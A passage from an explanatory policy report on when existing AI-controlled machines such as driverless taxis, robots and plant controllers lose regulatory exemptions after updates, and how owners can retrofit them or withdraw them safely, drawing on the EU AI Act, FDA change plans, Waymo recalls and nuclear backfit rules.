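Exempting existing machines only from duties that are expensive to add later would narrow the gap between old and new machines. It would also make the law more complicated, because regulators would have to decide duty by duty what owners of old machines can reasonably do, and inspectors would need to know which rules apply to each machine.

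Lawmakers could remove the advantage that exemptions give companies with existing machines by requiring old and new machines to comply on the same later date, though a finished taxi might still cost more to change than a new design. But until that date, companies could keep adding taxis without the required second braking system, even where fitting it at the factory would be cheap.

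## When an updated system stops counting as an existing one

An exemption for existing machines covers a particular system, but an AI system's software rarely stays the same for long. Suppose a law exempts a driverless taxi from needing a second braking system, and the developer updates the taxi's software every month. After five years and 60 updates, the software may have little in common with the version that lawmakers exempted.

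If every update ended the exemption, owners would have a reason to refuse safety fixes. For example, an owner who installed an update that prevented $500 of expected harm would then have to spend $10,000 on brakes. But if updates never ended the exemption, a developer could gradually turn an exempt delivery robot into a very different machine without having to meet the new rule.

### The EU's definition of a substantial modification

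The EU's AI Act draws this line with the term "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains how it works. The term covers a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also do one of two things:

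- affect the system's compliance with those requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight
- alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

If an update stops a system from counting as an existing one, the law treats the system as new and requires a new assessment. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties, so a gas company that retrained a safety monitor it had bought could become as responsible for it as the original developer.

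The definition builds on a test in the European Commission's "Blue Guide", a non-binding handbook on EU product rules. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide* describes this as a three-point test for products that have undergone important changes or an overhaul. A product counts as new if it meets all three conditions:

1. Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
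2. The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

Maintenance doesn't normally turn an existing system into a new one. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide* gives the example of a repair with spare parts that perform better because technology has improved. The repaired product isn't new if its performance stays within the range its designers planned. The guide has a similar rule for software, and also lets companies reuse old test results for anything the change didn't affect.

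The AI Act's definition is broader in that it doesn't require the risk to increase. CERRE calls the definition "direction-neutral", so an unplanned update that made a system safer might count if it affected compliance. One of the Act's recitals gives a change of operating system as an example. A regulator would probably not punish an obvious improvement, but the wording gives a cautious company some reason to delay one.

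### Exempt systems have no assessment to compare with

Article 111 exempts existing high-risk systems until they undergo "significant changes" in their design. A recital of the original Act treats this phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", but the definition of that term doesn't fit exempt systems well. It depends on whether the provider planned the change in the initial conformity assessment. An exempt system may never have had such an assessment under the Act, in which case its provider has no approved list of planned changes.

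The 2026 amendment is also unclear about how much change ends the exemption. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a recital continues the exemption as long as the design "remains unchanged", but also provides that only a "significant" change ends it. A minor bug fix would end the exemption under the first wording but not the second. A court would probably apply the second, because the article itself refers to significant changes.

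It is also unclear whether a new use can end the exemption. The original recital mentions changes in "design or intended purpose", while the article mentions only design. A company that moved an unchanged system to a more dangerous job could argue that the system is still exempt under the article's text. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

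### What makes a system the same over time

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) considers when a changed AI system is still the same system under the AI Act. The question resembles the old philosophical puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time until none of the original wood is left. Ferrario argues that the answer depends less on the system's parts than on its purpose and how well it meets the requirements for that purpose.

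Ferrario considers a system the same at two different times only if three features match. The first is its technical function, such as sorting patients by urgency. The second is its "trustworthiness profile", the list of requirements that define proper functioning, for example on accuracy, safety and fairness. The third is its "trustworthiness level", which is how well it meets those requirements overall.

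In Ferrario's example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease then changes the mix of patients, and the developer retrains the model overnight for about a month. The developer also adds fairness rules and a new way to explain results, while the hospital's own engineers make changes the developer doesn't supervise. Accuracy stays stable, so the developer insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Under Ferrario's criterion, the clinicians are right unless the developer had planned the changes, because the new fairness rules and explanations alter the profile.

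Ferrario argues that the AI Act already relies on a similar idea. The conformity assessment records the system's purpose and requirements, monitoring checks whether the system still meets them, and a substantial modification marks the end of the old system. But the Act does not provide a way to combine many measurements into an overall level. Ferrario proposes dividing that level into a few broad bands. A small drop in accuracy would then change nothing, but a fall into a lower band would prompt a new assessment.

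A combined score can hide a dangerous trade-off. If an update raises a robot's accuracy score from 90 to 98 but lowers its safety score from 90 to 84, the average rises from 90 to 91 although the robot is less safe. A separate minimum for safety would prevent this. Ferrario accepts that the weights in the combined score depend on the context and the designer, and asks developers to declare and justify them.

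The criterion is also awkward as a rule for ending exemptions. Read literally, it requires the level to stay the same, so a large improvement would create a new system, as a decline would. Ferrario mostly discusses declines, and lawmakers could adopt only that part. Ferrario offers the framework to make such decisions auditable and hasn't tested it as a compliance procedure.

The paper's other main claim is that the Act has no clear test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. This matters because the EU's exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Two robots could leave the factory with identical software, learn in different warehouses, and still have the same model name after one has become much worse at noticing people.

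### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA has a way to avoid judging every update after the developer has written it. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application. The agency's guidance for AI devices divides a plan into three parts:

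- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the model on data from a new sensor.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the results the update must achieve.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together, and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

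A plan that only promised to "improve performance" would be too vague. The device must also keep its intended use, so the plan for a pump that treats adults with type 1 diabetes couldn't include changing it to treat another disease. If an update falls outside the plan or fails its tests, the usual rules determine whether the manufacturer needs a new authorisation. Substantial changes to the plan itself generally require a new authorisation.

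Under the 2022 law, a manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that its new device is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the older device as the FDA authorised it, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, each update could slightly lower the standard for the next device, as happened with the chain of comparisons behind the ASR hip implant.

A plan for a driverless taxi might allow monthly retraining on video from the city it already serves. The developer would test each new version on a fixed set of recorded and simulated scenes, and reject it if it missed more pedestrians or cyclists than the version in use. The developer would release a version that passed to 50 cars before the rest of the fleet, and keep the old version ready in case it had to switch back. A higher top speed, a different kind of sensor or a city with heavy snow would fall outside the plan.

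Staged release matters more for vehicles and robots than for most devices on the FDA's list. If an update makes scan-reading software worse, a radiologist may catch its errors before anyone acts on them. A bad update to a robot can immediately affect how it moves, and the same fault can appear in thousands of robots overnight.

The EU has a narrower version of this idea. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as the assessor will allow. CERRE notes that how they describe those changes affects who bears the cost of reassessment later. Ferrario doubts that anyone could anticipate every permissible change, especially for systems built on generative models.

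Existing machines would need an extra step, because no regulator has assessed them under the new rule. Lawmakers could let owners keep an exemption if they recorded how the machine performed on the cut-off date and filed a plan for later changes. Owners and regulators could then compare updates with that record and plan, and an old machine would not have to meet every new standard.

### Security patches and retraining

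A security patch should be the easiest case. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, has its own rule on substantial modification. Under the Act's recitals, reproduced by Springlex (2024), a security update that fixes a known weakness generally doesn't count as a substantial modification if its only purpose is to reduce cybersecurity risk, even if it alters some functions. Adding icons or languages to a screen usually doesn't count either, but adding a feature that changes what the product was meant to do can.

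Fixes to learned software are harder to keep separate from other changes. Suppose printed signs can mislead a delivery robot, and the developer retrains its model to ignore them. The update closes a security hole, but the robot might also start ignoring a real "wet floor" sign. Someone has to test the robot to determine whether it is still the same for legal purposes, because the developer's label for the update isn't enough.

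Retraining on new roads raises the same problem. If a city opens a ring road and a taxi company adds video of it to the training data, the cars still do the same job in the same city, but they may get better at long slip roads and worse at level crossings. CERRE describes a similar effect in recruitment software, where routine retraining on recent applications can make the software more accurate for some groups of people and less accurate for others.

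Rare failures are difficult to measure. If serious crashes happen at random, a developer needs about 3 million miles without one to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million miles. At their recent pace in California, Waymo's cars would cover that distance in about eight days. A competitor with 50 cars driving 200 miles a day each would need 300 days. Either company would also be testing the update on the public unless it did most of the testing in simulation, where the results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces real streets.

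### A new city with unchanged software

A self-driving taxi can become more dangerous without any update. If a company moves cars from Phoenix to Minneapolis, the same software has to handle snow, hidden lane markings and pedestrians in heavy coats, and its tests in Arizona don't show how well it will do that.

The AI Act's definition of intended purpose suggests how a rule for driverless taxis could treat this move. Ferrario notes that this purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider describes. The move would change the car's intended purpose if the provider had specified Phoenix or ruled out snow in the car's documents, but it might not if the provider had specified only "urban roads". Ferrario therefore recommends more precise purpose statements that list operating conditions and excluded uses.

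An exemption attached to each deployment would avoid most of this argument. The taxi would lose its exemption when it left Phoenix, regardless of what was written in its documents. But a delivery robot might also lose its exemption by moving between two identical floors of an office building.

### A plant controller that keeps learning

Suppose a chemical plant's controller adjusts its own numerical weights every night, using the previous day's results. It has no separate updates for a regulator to inspect. If changing any weight creates a new system, the controller would count as a new system every day.

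Limits on the controller's behaviour work better here than limits on its software. The plant's owner might require the controller to keep the liquid within 5% of its target level and to move a valve by no more than 3% at a time. The controller could then learn freely within those limits. If it started letting the level drift by 7% after the plant changed its raw material, it would have left the range the owner had tested. Conventional software could enforce the limit on valve movements, but an alarm could only report that the level had already drifted.

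Under the EU's rule for learning systems, these limits would belong in the initial assessment. An exempt controller may not have one, so its owner would be wise to record the limits and the controller's performance before the cut-off date. Otherwise it would be hard to prove years later that learning hadn't changed the controller significantly.

### Replacing a robot's controller with a general-purpose model

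A warehouse robot might have two arms and a controller that only lets it move boxes between shelves. If its manufacturer replaced the controller with a general-purpose model in 2029, the robot could also follow spoken orders, open doors and use tools. Its body and motors would be the same, and its owner might still use it only to move boxes. But it could now do many other things if a worker asked or an attacker took control.

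Vermeer and colleagues warn about this kind of software update. They suggest giving a robot only the features its job requires and having regulators ask for a justification whenever someone adds a capability. They apply this to hardware too, since a robot without enough onboard computing power can't run a large model by itself.

The researchers also suggest allowing updates only while a robot is at rest and connected by cable to an authorised charging station. This would make it harder for an attacker to install software remotely and give an inspector a record of each change. Neither measure would help much if the robot took its instructions from a model in a data centre, because the new capability would arrive over the network and need little computing power on board.

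Under the EU tests, the new controller would probably count as a substantial modification, since it changes the robot's performance and creates hazards that the original assessment is unlikely to have covered. According to Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a Commission document on the Cyber Resilience Act gives a similar household example, in which a smart TV gains control of other home devices through an update.

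### A hosted model that its supplier changes

A machine's owner may not know that anything has changed. Suppose a robot sends its camera images to a hosted model, and the supplier replaces that model with a newer one. The software on the robot and the name of the service stay the same, but the robot might now respond to "clear the table" by throwing everything away.

It is unclear who has modified the robot. The supplier changed the model but may not know that it controls a robot. The manufacturer designed the connection but didn't choose when the model changed, and the owner did nothing. CERRE finds that the AI Act barely addresses how companies should notify each other of changes, and that a third party who modifies a system appears to have no direct duty to tell the original provider.

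Suppliers often test a new version by sending it a random share of requests. Two robots in the same warehouse could then run on different models for a week. CERRE considers it unclear whether such a trial counts as research or as deployment of a modified system.

A contract can require the supplier to give notice before changing the model and to keep a fixed version available, which would give the robot's manufacturer time to test the replacement. But suppliers eventually retire old models, so this only postpones the change. An owner who wanted to keep an exemption for ten years would be safer with a model on a local computer, though someone would still have to supply security patches.

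### Three tests for ending an exemption

A law could end an exemption when the code changes, when the machine's capabilities change or when its use changes. "Capabilities" here means what the machine can do and how safely it does it. The table compares the results with what seems sensible in each case.

| Case | Should the exemption end? | Changed code | Changed capability | Changed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
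| Security patch | No, if it only fixes the weakness | Wrong: ends it | Right | Right |
| Retraining on new roads | Only if driving gets less safe | Wrong when driving is as safe or safer | Right, with enough testing | Misses less safe driving |
| New city, same software | Yes, if conditions differ in ways that matter | Wrong: keeps it | Wrong if tests use only the old conditions | Right |
| Plant controller that keeps learning | Only if it leaves its tested limits | Wrong: ends it almost at once | Right, if someone measures | Misses gradual drift |
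| General-purpose model in a robot | Yes | Right | Right | Wrong if the robot keeps its old job |
| Hosted model changed by its supplier | Only if the machine gains risky abilities or becomes less safe | Depends on whether the supplier's model counts as code | Right, if someone notices | Misses the change |

The code test is the easiest to apply, because a computer can compare two files in seconds. But it makes the most mistakes, because it treats a corrected spelling error the same as a new controller. It can also miss changes that come from another system. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital's risk-scoring software feeds its scores into a separate system that suggests doses of anaesthetic. When the risk-scoring software gets an update, those suggestions can get worse even though the dosing software's code hasn't changed.

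The capability test gives the best results in the table, but it depends on expensive measurements that owners have little reason to make if a bad result would end their exemption. The use test is simpler and covers the new-city case, but it would not cover a robot that gained dangerous abilities while doing the same work.

A sensible law could require a check of the machine when its code changes, without automatically ending its exemption. Owners or suppliers would log each update and run a standard set of safety tests. The exemption would end if the machine had gained a risky capability, become less safe or moved to a materially different use. A controller that keeps learning has no separate updates to log, so its owner would run the tests on a schedule. Owners could then install security patches without losing the exemption, though they would have to do some testing.

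The tests also have to compare each update with the version in use on the cut-off date, because small declines can add up. Suppose a robot fails to detect 4 out of every 1,000 people on that date, and each of ten updates raises the number by one. If the law compared each update only with the previous version and ignored any increase smaller than 2 per 1,000, all ten would pass, and the robot would end up missing 14 people per 1,000. The second update would fail if it were compared with the original version.

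The think tank CERRE suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' compliance costs. It generally favours keeping routine updates outside the rules. Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper's series, though CERRE says its research is independent. CERRE's concern about discouraging improvements is still reasonable. The cumulative check would cost fairly little if owners kept a working copy of the software from the cut-off date. The owner of a robot that uses a hosted model can't keep such a copy, so the supplier would have to preserve the old model or at least the results of its safety tests.

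## Changing existing systems to comply, or switching them off

If a new law doesn't exempt an existing machine, the owner can either change the machine to comply or stop using its AI. Changing software can take days, while fitting new parts can take years. Switching the AI off takes seconds, but the machine may then be in a dangerous place, or nobody may be ready to take over its job.

### What software can add and what needs new parts

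Vermeer and colleagues suggest several safety features that lawmakers could require in mobile robots. A manufacturer could add parts of most of them to a finished robot with a software update:

| Requirement | What software can do | What may need new parts |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed, reach and force | Lower the maximum the motors will accept | A limiter that still works if the software fails |
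| Updates only by cable | Turn off wireless updating | Authorised charging stations, and sockets on robots without them |
| Secure wireless control by authorised people | Encrypt the link and check who is sending | A radio, if the robot has none |
| Keep-away signals | Obey boundaries on a stored map | A receiver in the robot and a transmitter at each site |
| Safe-shutdown modes | Choose a safe place and go there | A receiver for shutdown orders, and better sensors on simple robots |
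| Status beacon | Flash existing lights or play a sound | A radio transmitter |

A keep-away transmitter at an oil depot would broadcast a signal marking a boundary that drones must not cross. A drone with an internet connection could receive the same boundary as a map update, without a new part, but it wouldn't receive new boundaries if the connection failed.

Under California rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can tell a driverless-car company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes. California DMV's *Statement of reasons for the modified regulatory text* adds that the direction must last as long as the officials specify. The cars need no new receiver because the company uses its existing connection to them, but the network has to keep working during the emergency.

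Some retrofits could make an old robot less safe. A warehouse robot without a radio can't be hijacked by radio, and adding one to meet a requirement for authorised human control would make that possible. It might be better to exempt the robot from that one requirement, provided it has an emergency stop that staff can reach.

A software limit that runs on the same computer as the AI also doesn't replace an independent cut-out.

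### Recalls that take two weeks

In the United States, a company must recall a vehicle with a safety defect even if a software update can fix it. Waymo recalled 3,067 driverless cars in December 2025 because some had slowed or stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo had already installed a fix on every car between 5 and 17 November, according to the report it filed with the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). It could do this quickly because it owned all the cars and didn't have to wait for customers to bring them in.

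The fault had also come from an update. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and some cars began to classify themselves as blocking the bus and needing to move.

It is doubtful whether the fix worked. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining further school-bus incidents in Austin in January 2026. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November because most of the violations happened after the company reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Counting the updated cars confirms that the owner installed the software, but it takes months of driving to find out whether the cars' behaviour changed.

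Waymo had a similar problem in May 2026, when seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes at roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how the company restricted freeway driving while it looked for the cause, then updated all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another active construction closure.

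Limiting where a machine works can be faster than changing how it behaves. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove slowly into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep 3,791 cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, shows that the company was still developing the permanent fix. A law could likewise require a temporary limit on where a machine works immediately and allow more time for the repair.

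### A railway retrofit that took twelve years

Physical retrofits can take much longer. In 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress then ordered US railways to install positive train control on main lines that carried passengers or certain poisonous chemicals. The system automatically brakes a train that is about to pass a stop signal or is going too fast.

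US railways originally had until the end of 2015 to install positive train control, which can stop a train automatically. They had to put equipment on locomotives, beside the track and in control centres, and one company's locomotives had to work on another's lines. Congress later moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and let railways that had made enough progress take until the end of 2020. The railways finished in December 2020, with the system working on about 57,500 miles of route.

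In May 2015, during the delay in introducing positive train control, an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at about twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight passengers. The system wasn't yet working on that stretch, and investigators concluded that it would have prevented the crash.

A second braking system for driverless taxis would be easier to install than train control, because each car could use it as soon as a mechanic had fitted it. Keep-away signals are more like train control. A receiver in a drone does nothing until somebody installs a transmitter at the oil depot, so drone owners and depot owners each have a reason to wait for the other.

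### The nuclear regulator's cost test

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decades of experience with ordering changes to plants it has already licensed, which it calls backfits. Under the rule it adopted in 1988, it must normally establish two things before it can order one:

1. The change would substantially increase the protection of the public or of national security.
2. That increase justifies the cost, including the cost of shutting the plant while the work is done.

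The same test could apply to a learned controller. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of a $20 million accident, and an independent shutdown system would halve that chance. The system would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year. At $1.5 million, it would be worth installing in a plant with 20 years left to run, where it would prevent $2 million of expected harm, but not in one with ten years left. Old plants would therefore be exempt more often, even though some are more dangerous.

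The first condition also rules out some cheap improvements. A $5,000 alarm that prevented $6,000 of harm would pay for itself, but it might not increase safety substantially.

The NRC can order a change without justifying its cost if the change brings a plant into line with its licence or existing rules, is necessary for adequate protection, or follows from a new decision about how much protection is adequate. Cost can still influence how the plant makes the change. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC ordered plants to prepare portable pumps and generators on the grounds that adequate protection required them. It later decided not to require radiation filters on the vents of some reactors, after its staff estimated that the measurable benefits were worth less than the cost.

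"Adequate protection" has no fixed numerical meaning, so the exceptions give the regulator considerable freedom. Cost estimates would be a bigger problem for AI, because nuclear engineers have studied pump and valve failures for decades, while a regulator might have almost no accident data on a learned controller. Without that data, whichever side had the burden of proof would often lose. It might be fairer to make the regulator justify requiring expensive hardware and make owners justify refusing a cheap software limit.

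### Withdrawing permission for one use

After the November incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew Waymo's permission to run driverless cars on the state's freeways, for both testing and passenger service, from 11 November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's reason as "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". The DMV also cited a car that appeared to try to get round highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic.

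The ban has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that before the ban is lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. That may take some time. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that on 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the repair.

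The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that Waymo's cars still use ordinary streets in California, and that the company has suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeways could change the length and cost of rides. Avoiding freeways also moves some trips onto streets with more junctions and pedestrians, where crashes are usually more frequent per mile. The ban protects people working on freeways, but its effect on everyone else's safety is harder to predict.

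### Where each machine can safely stop

A full withdrawal has to bring each machine to a safe state before removing the AI that controls it.

**A driverless car** needs its software until it has parked, so an order to withdraw a fleet should switch off the driving software last.

A drone has to land before its battery runs out. With six minutes of charge left and a speed of 15 metres a second, it can reach a landing place up to 5.4 km away in still air. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a drone with nowhere to land needs somewhere to crash without killing anyone or destroying critical infrastructure. For a malfunctioning robot, they rank avoiding people first, avoiding critical infrastructure second, and reaching a place where it can wait for repair third.

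A chemical plant still contains hot, pressurised or reacting material after its controller stops. Operators may have to cut the feed, reduce the heat and lower the pressure in a particular order while cooling continues, which can take hours. Shutting down and restarting can be riskier than normal running, because staff do unfamiliar tasks while temperatures and pressures change. If people or older software can run the process safely, handing control to them is usually better than stopping the plant.

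**An insulin pump** can't safely be switched off without a replacement, because the body always needs some insulin. If a law banned only automated dosing, the pump could return to a preset rate, but someone who had relied on automation for years might not have an up-to-date preset. If the law banned the whole pump, the patient would need a prescription for injections, and training in how to use them, before the pump stopped working.

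### What happened when fleets stopped

Putting a machine into its safe state can be dangerous if the machine has wrong information about its surroundings. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software did not recognise that she was underneath. The taxi then tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, and dragged her about six metres.

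Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped running its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise is the only company to have lost both permits. The suspension probably caused passengers little trouble, since Cruise had fewer than a thousand cars and people could take other taxis.

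A much larger fleet stopped on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the city's transport authority, more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and a Waymo car made one ambulance 40 minutes late. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars, so the authority may have counted some cars more than once, or the fleet estimate may be too low.

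The cars still had power and working software. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of failed traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Stanford CIS, a university centre for technology and law, quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

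A small shortage of staff can produce a long queue. If cars sent 150 requests a minute and staff could answer 100 (invented figures), 1,000 cars would be waiting after 20 minutes, and the last car would wait another ten minutes. Stanford CIS observes that stuck taxis blocked each other, so remote staff might have needed to move them in a particular order rather than treat each car separately.

Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves. The company also planned an update to help cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That might shorten the queue next time, but it would also remove some of the human checks.

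A legal shutdown order could produce the same gridlock if it made every car stop at once. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." A safer order would require the cars to take no new passengers, finish or shorten their current trips, and park clear of traffic. Remote staff would have to keep working until the last car had parked.

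### How owners come to depend on AI

The longer a machine runs on AI, the harder it can be to return to manual control. Operators forget how to do the work, and the company may stop employing enough of them. Keeping one person at a control desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs before holidays and illness. A refinery that cut those jobs after installing an AI controller couldn't restore manual control immediately, even if the old screens and valves still worked.

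Staffing a large robotaxi fleet with human drivers would take longer. If Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars each needed two drivers every day, and each driver worked five days a week, the company would need about 11,200 drivers. It would also have to train them and get them licensed, while other firms might be hiring from the same pool.

Some owners couldn't switch to human drivers because their vehicles have no manual controls. Waymo's cars have steering wheels, but Amazon's Zoox taxis and Tesla's Cybercab do not. Removing manual controls can save money and space, but it makes the machine useless without its AI, and someone may have to tow it when it stops.

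Dependence on one supplier can make many sites fail together. The San Francisco taxis all relied on the same remote service, so a sudden surge in requests for help affected the whole fleet. Several factories might use different robots that all take instructions from one hosted model. If the government shut that model down, the factories would all need replacements on the same day and compete for the same engineers. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require them to have a backup ready.

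### The safety lost when driverless cars stop

Withdrawing driverless cars can increase injuries if human drivers replace them and crash more often. Much of the evidence that human drivers crash more often comes from Waymo.

In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study of 56.7 million miles that the company's driverless cars had covered in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January of that year. They compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, which they calculated from police reports and estimates of miles driven. They adjusted the human rates for unreported crashes and for differences in where the cars drove. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's safety chief giving a similar figure of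 "12 times fewer" such crashes.

An earlier study by Waymo and Swiss Re, an insurance company, used liability claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers. Claims don't depend on whether the police attended the crash, but they mainly capture crashes that somebody blames on the insured car.

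It would be surprising if such large differences were entirely due to the choice of comparison. Still, critics have several reasonable objections:

- Waymo helped produce both studies and chooses where its cars operate.
- The human averages include old cars and drunk drivers. A sober driver in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat.
- The studies covered too few miles to establish an effect on deaths, as Koopman has argued. At the average US rate of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles.

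The larger study also excluded freeways, so it can't show whether California was wrong to ban Waymo from them. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the Los Angeles Times independently analysed federal data, which relies on crash reports from companies. It found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

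A ban's effect on safety also depends on how passengers would travel instead. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and driverless taxis have one (invented rates). Waymo's taxis, which drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, would then have had about 33 injury crashes. They carried passengers for only about 17.3 million of those miles. If the passengers had driven those miles themselves, they would have had about 69 crashes, 36 more than the taxis. If they had taken human-driven taxis with just as many empty miles, there would have been about 133 crashes, 100 more than with the driverless taxis. If they had taken the train, there might have been fewer crashes than with the driverless taxis.

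These estimates apply to Waymo's cars on city streets. They don't show that a different company's taxi or a humanoid robot is safer than the person it replaces.

### Planning an orderly withdrawal

Suppose a water company uses learned controllers from one supplier to set pump speeds at 40 pumping stations, and a new law requires it to stop using them. To withdraw them in an orderly way, the company first has to list what each controller can change and what can take over from it. The law should require similar companies to send these lists to a regulator, which might otherwise discover too late that they all depend on the same contractor.

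Next the company tests the fallback at each station while the AI is still available. It might begin with an hour at a quiet time, then run the station without the AI for a week that includes a day of heavy demand. Without a test, the company might not discover that a manual valve has seized until it needs to turn it. Montana's lawmakers deleted a requirement for yearly tests of this kind.

The tests should measure more than whether water keeps flowing. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for robots that could be adapted here. They include how long it takes a person to gain control, whether recovery from one fault causes another, and whether a system still works after an update. The paper is mainly a proposal for how to test, and the robot software it builds on has not completed peer review. But a regulator would learn much more from a measured handover time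 than from a promise of "human oversight" in a manual.

The company can then reduce the AI's authority in stages. It might narrow the range of pump speeds the controller can choose, then let it only recommend speeds, and finally disconnect it. Each stage should last long enough to reveal problems, and the company should be able to pause if pressure alarms become more frequent. Austin's school district requested a similar limit when it asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during drop-off and pick-up times.

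The deadline should depend on how quickly people can do the work safely. If trained staff can convert two stations a week, 40 stations need 20 weeks. A 12-week deadline would leave 16 stations unfinished or push the company to skip tests. But extending the deadline whenever an owner is late gives careful owners no reward for finishing on time. One solution is to set a fixed date for each group of stations, start with those where an AI failure would do the most harm, and allow extensions only where a documented test has failed. An AI that poses an immediate danger may have to stop sooner, even without a good fallback.

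### Paying for the replacement

A government that orders a withdrawal also has to decide who pays for it, even where owners have no legal right to compensation. In one expensive example, the US Congress created a programme in 2020 to pay smaller phone and internet companies to replace network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, because US officials considered the equipment a security risk.

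Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC, which runs the programme, approved costs of about $4.98 billion. For several years the FCC could pay only about 40% of each company's approved costs. Some rural companies delayed the work or warned that they might have to close parts of their networks. In December 2024 Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion. Equipment that the government wanted removed quickly stayed in use for years, partly because Congress had underestimated the cost.

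The programme limited one cost by paying only for equipment that companies had obtained by the end of June 2020, so they couldn't keep buying Huawei equipment and expect taxpayers to replace it. An AI programme would need a similar cutoff date.

The cost of removing AI controllers would be harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of them. If 5,000 sites each needed $1 million for equipment and training (invented figures), the total would be $5 billion, almost the same as the cost of the Huawei programme. The estimate would double if there were 10,000 sites.

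Public money would do the most good where owners couldn't afford a fallback and other people would suffer if the AI stopped. Small waterworks and insulin users have a stronger case than Alphabet, which can afford to take its own taxis off the road. The government could pay for manual controls, training and tests without replacing the profits an owner expected from the AI. It would have to release the money before the final date, since a later refund wouldn't help a waterworks run its pumps during the changeover.

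## Five existing systems under four kinds of rule

The machine and the rule lawmakers choose determine whether an owner needs a replacement. The table below applies four rules to five systems already in use. Each rule simplifies a real text and extends it to all owners, including private companies and households.

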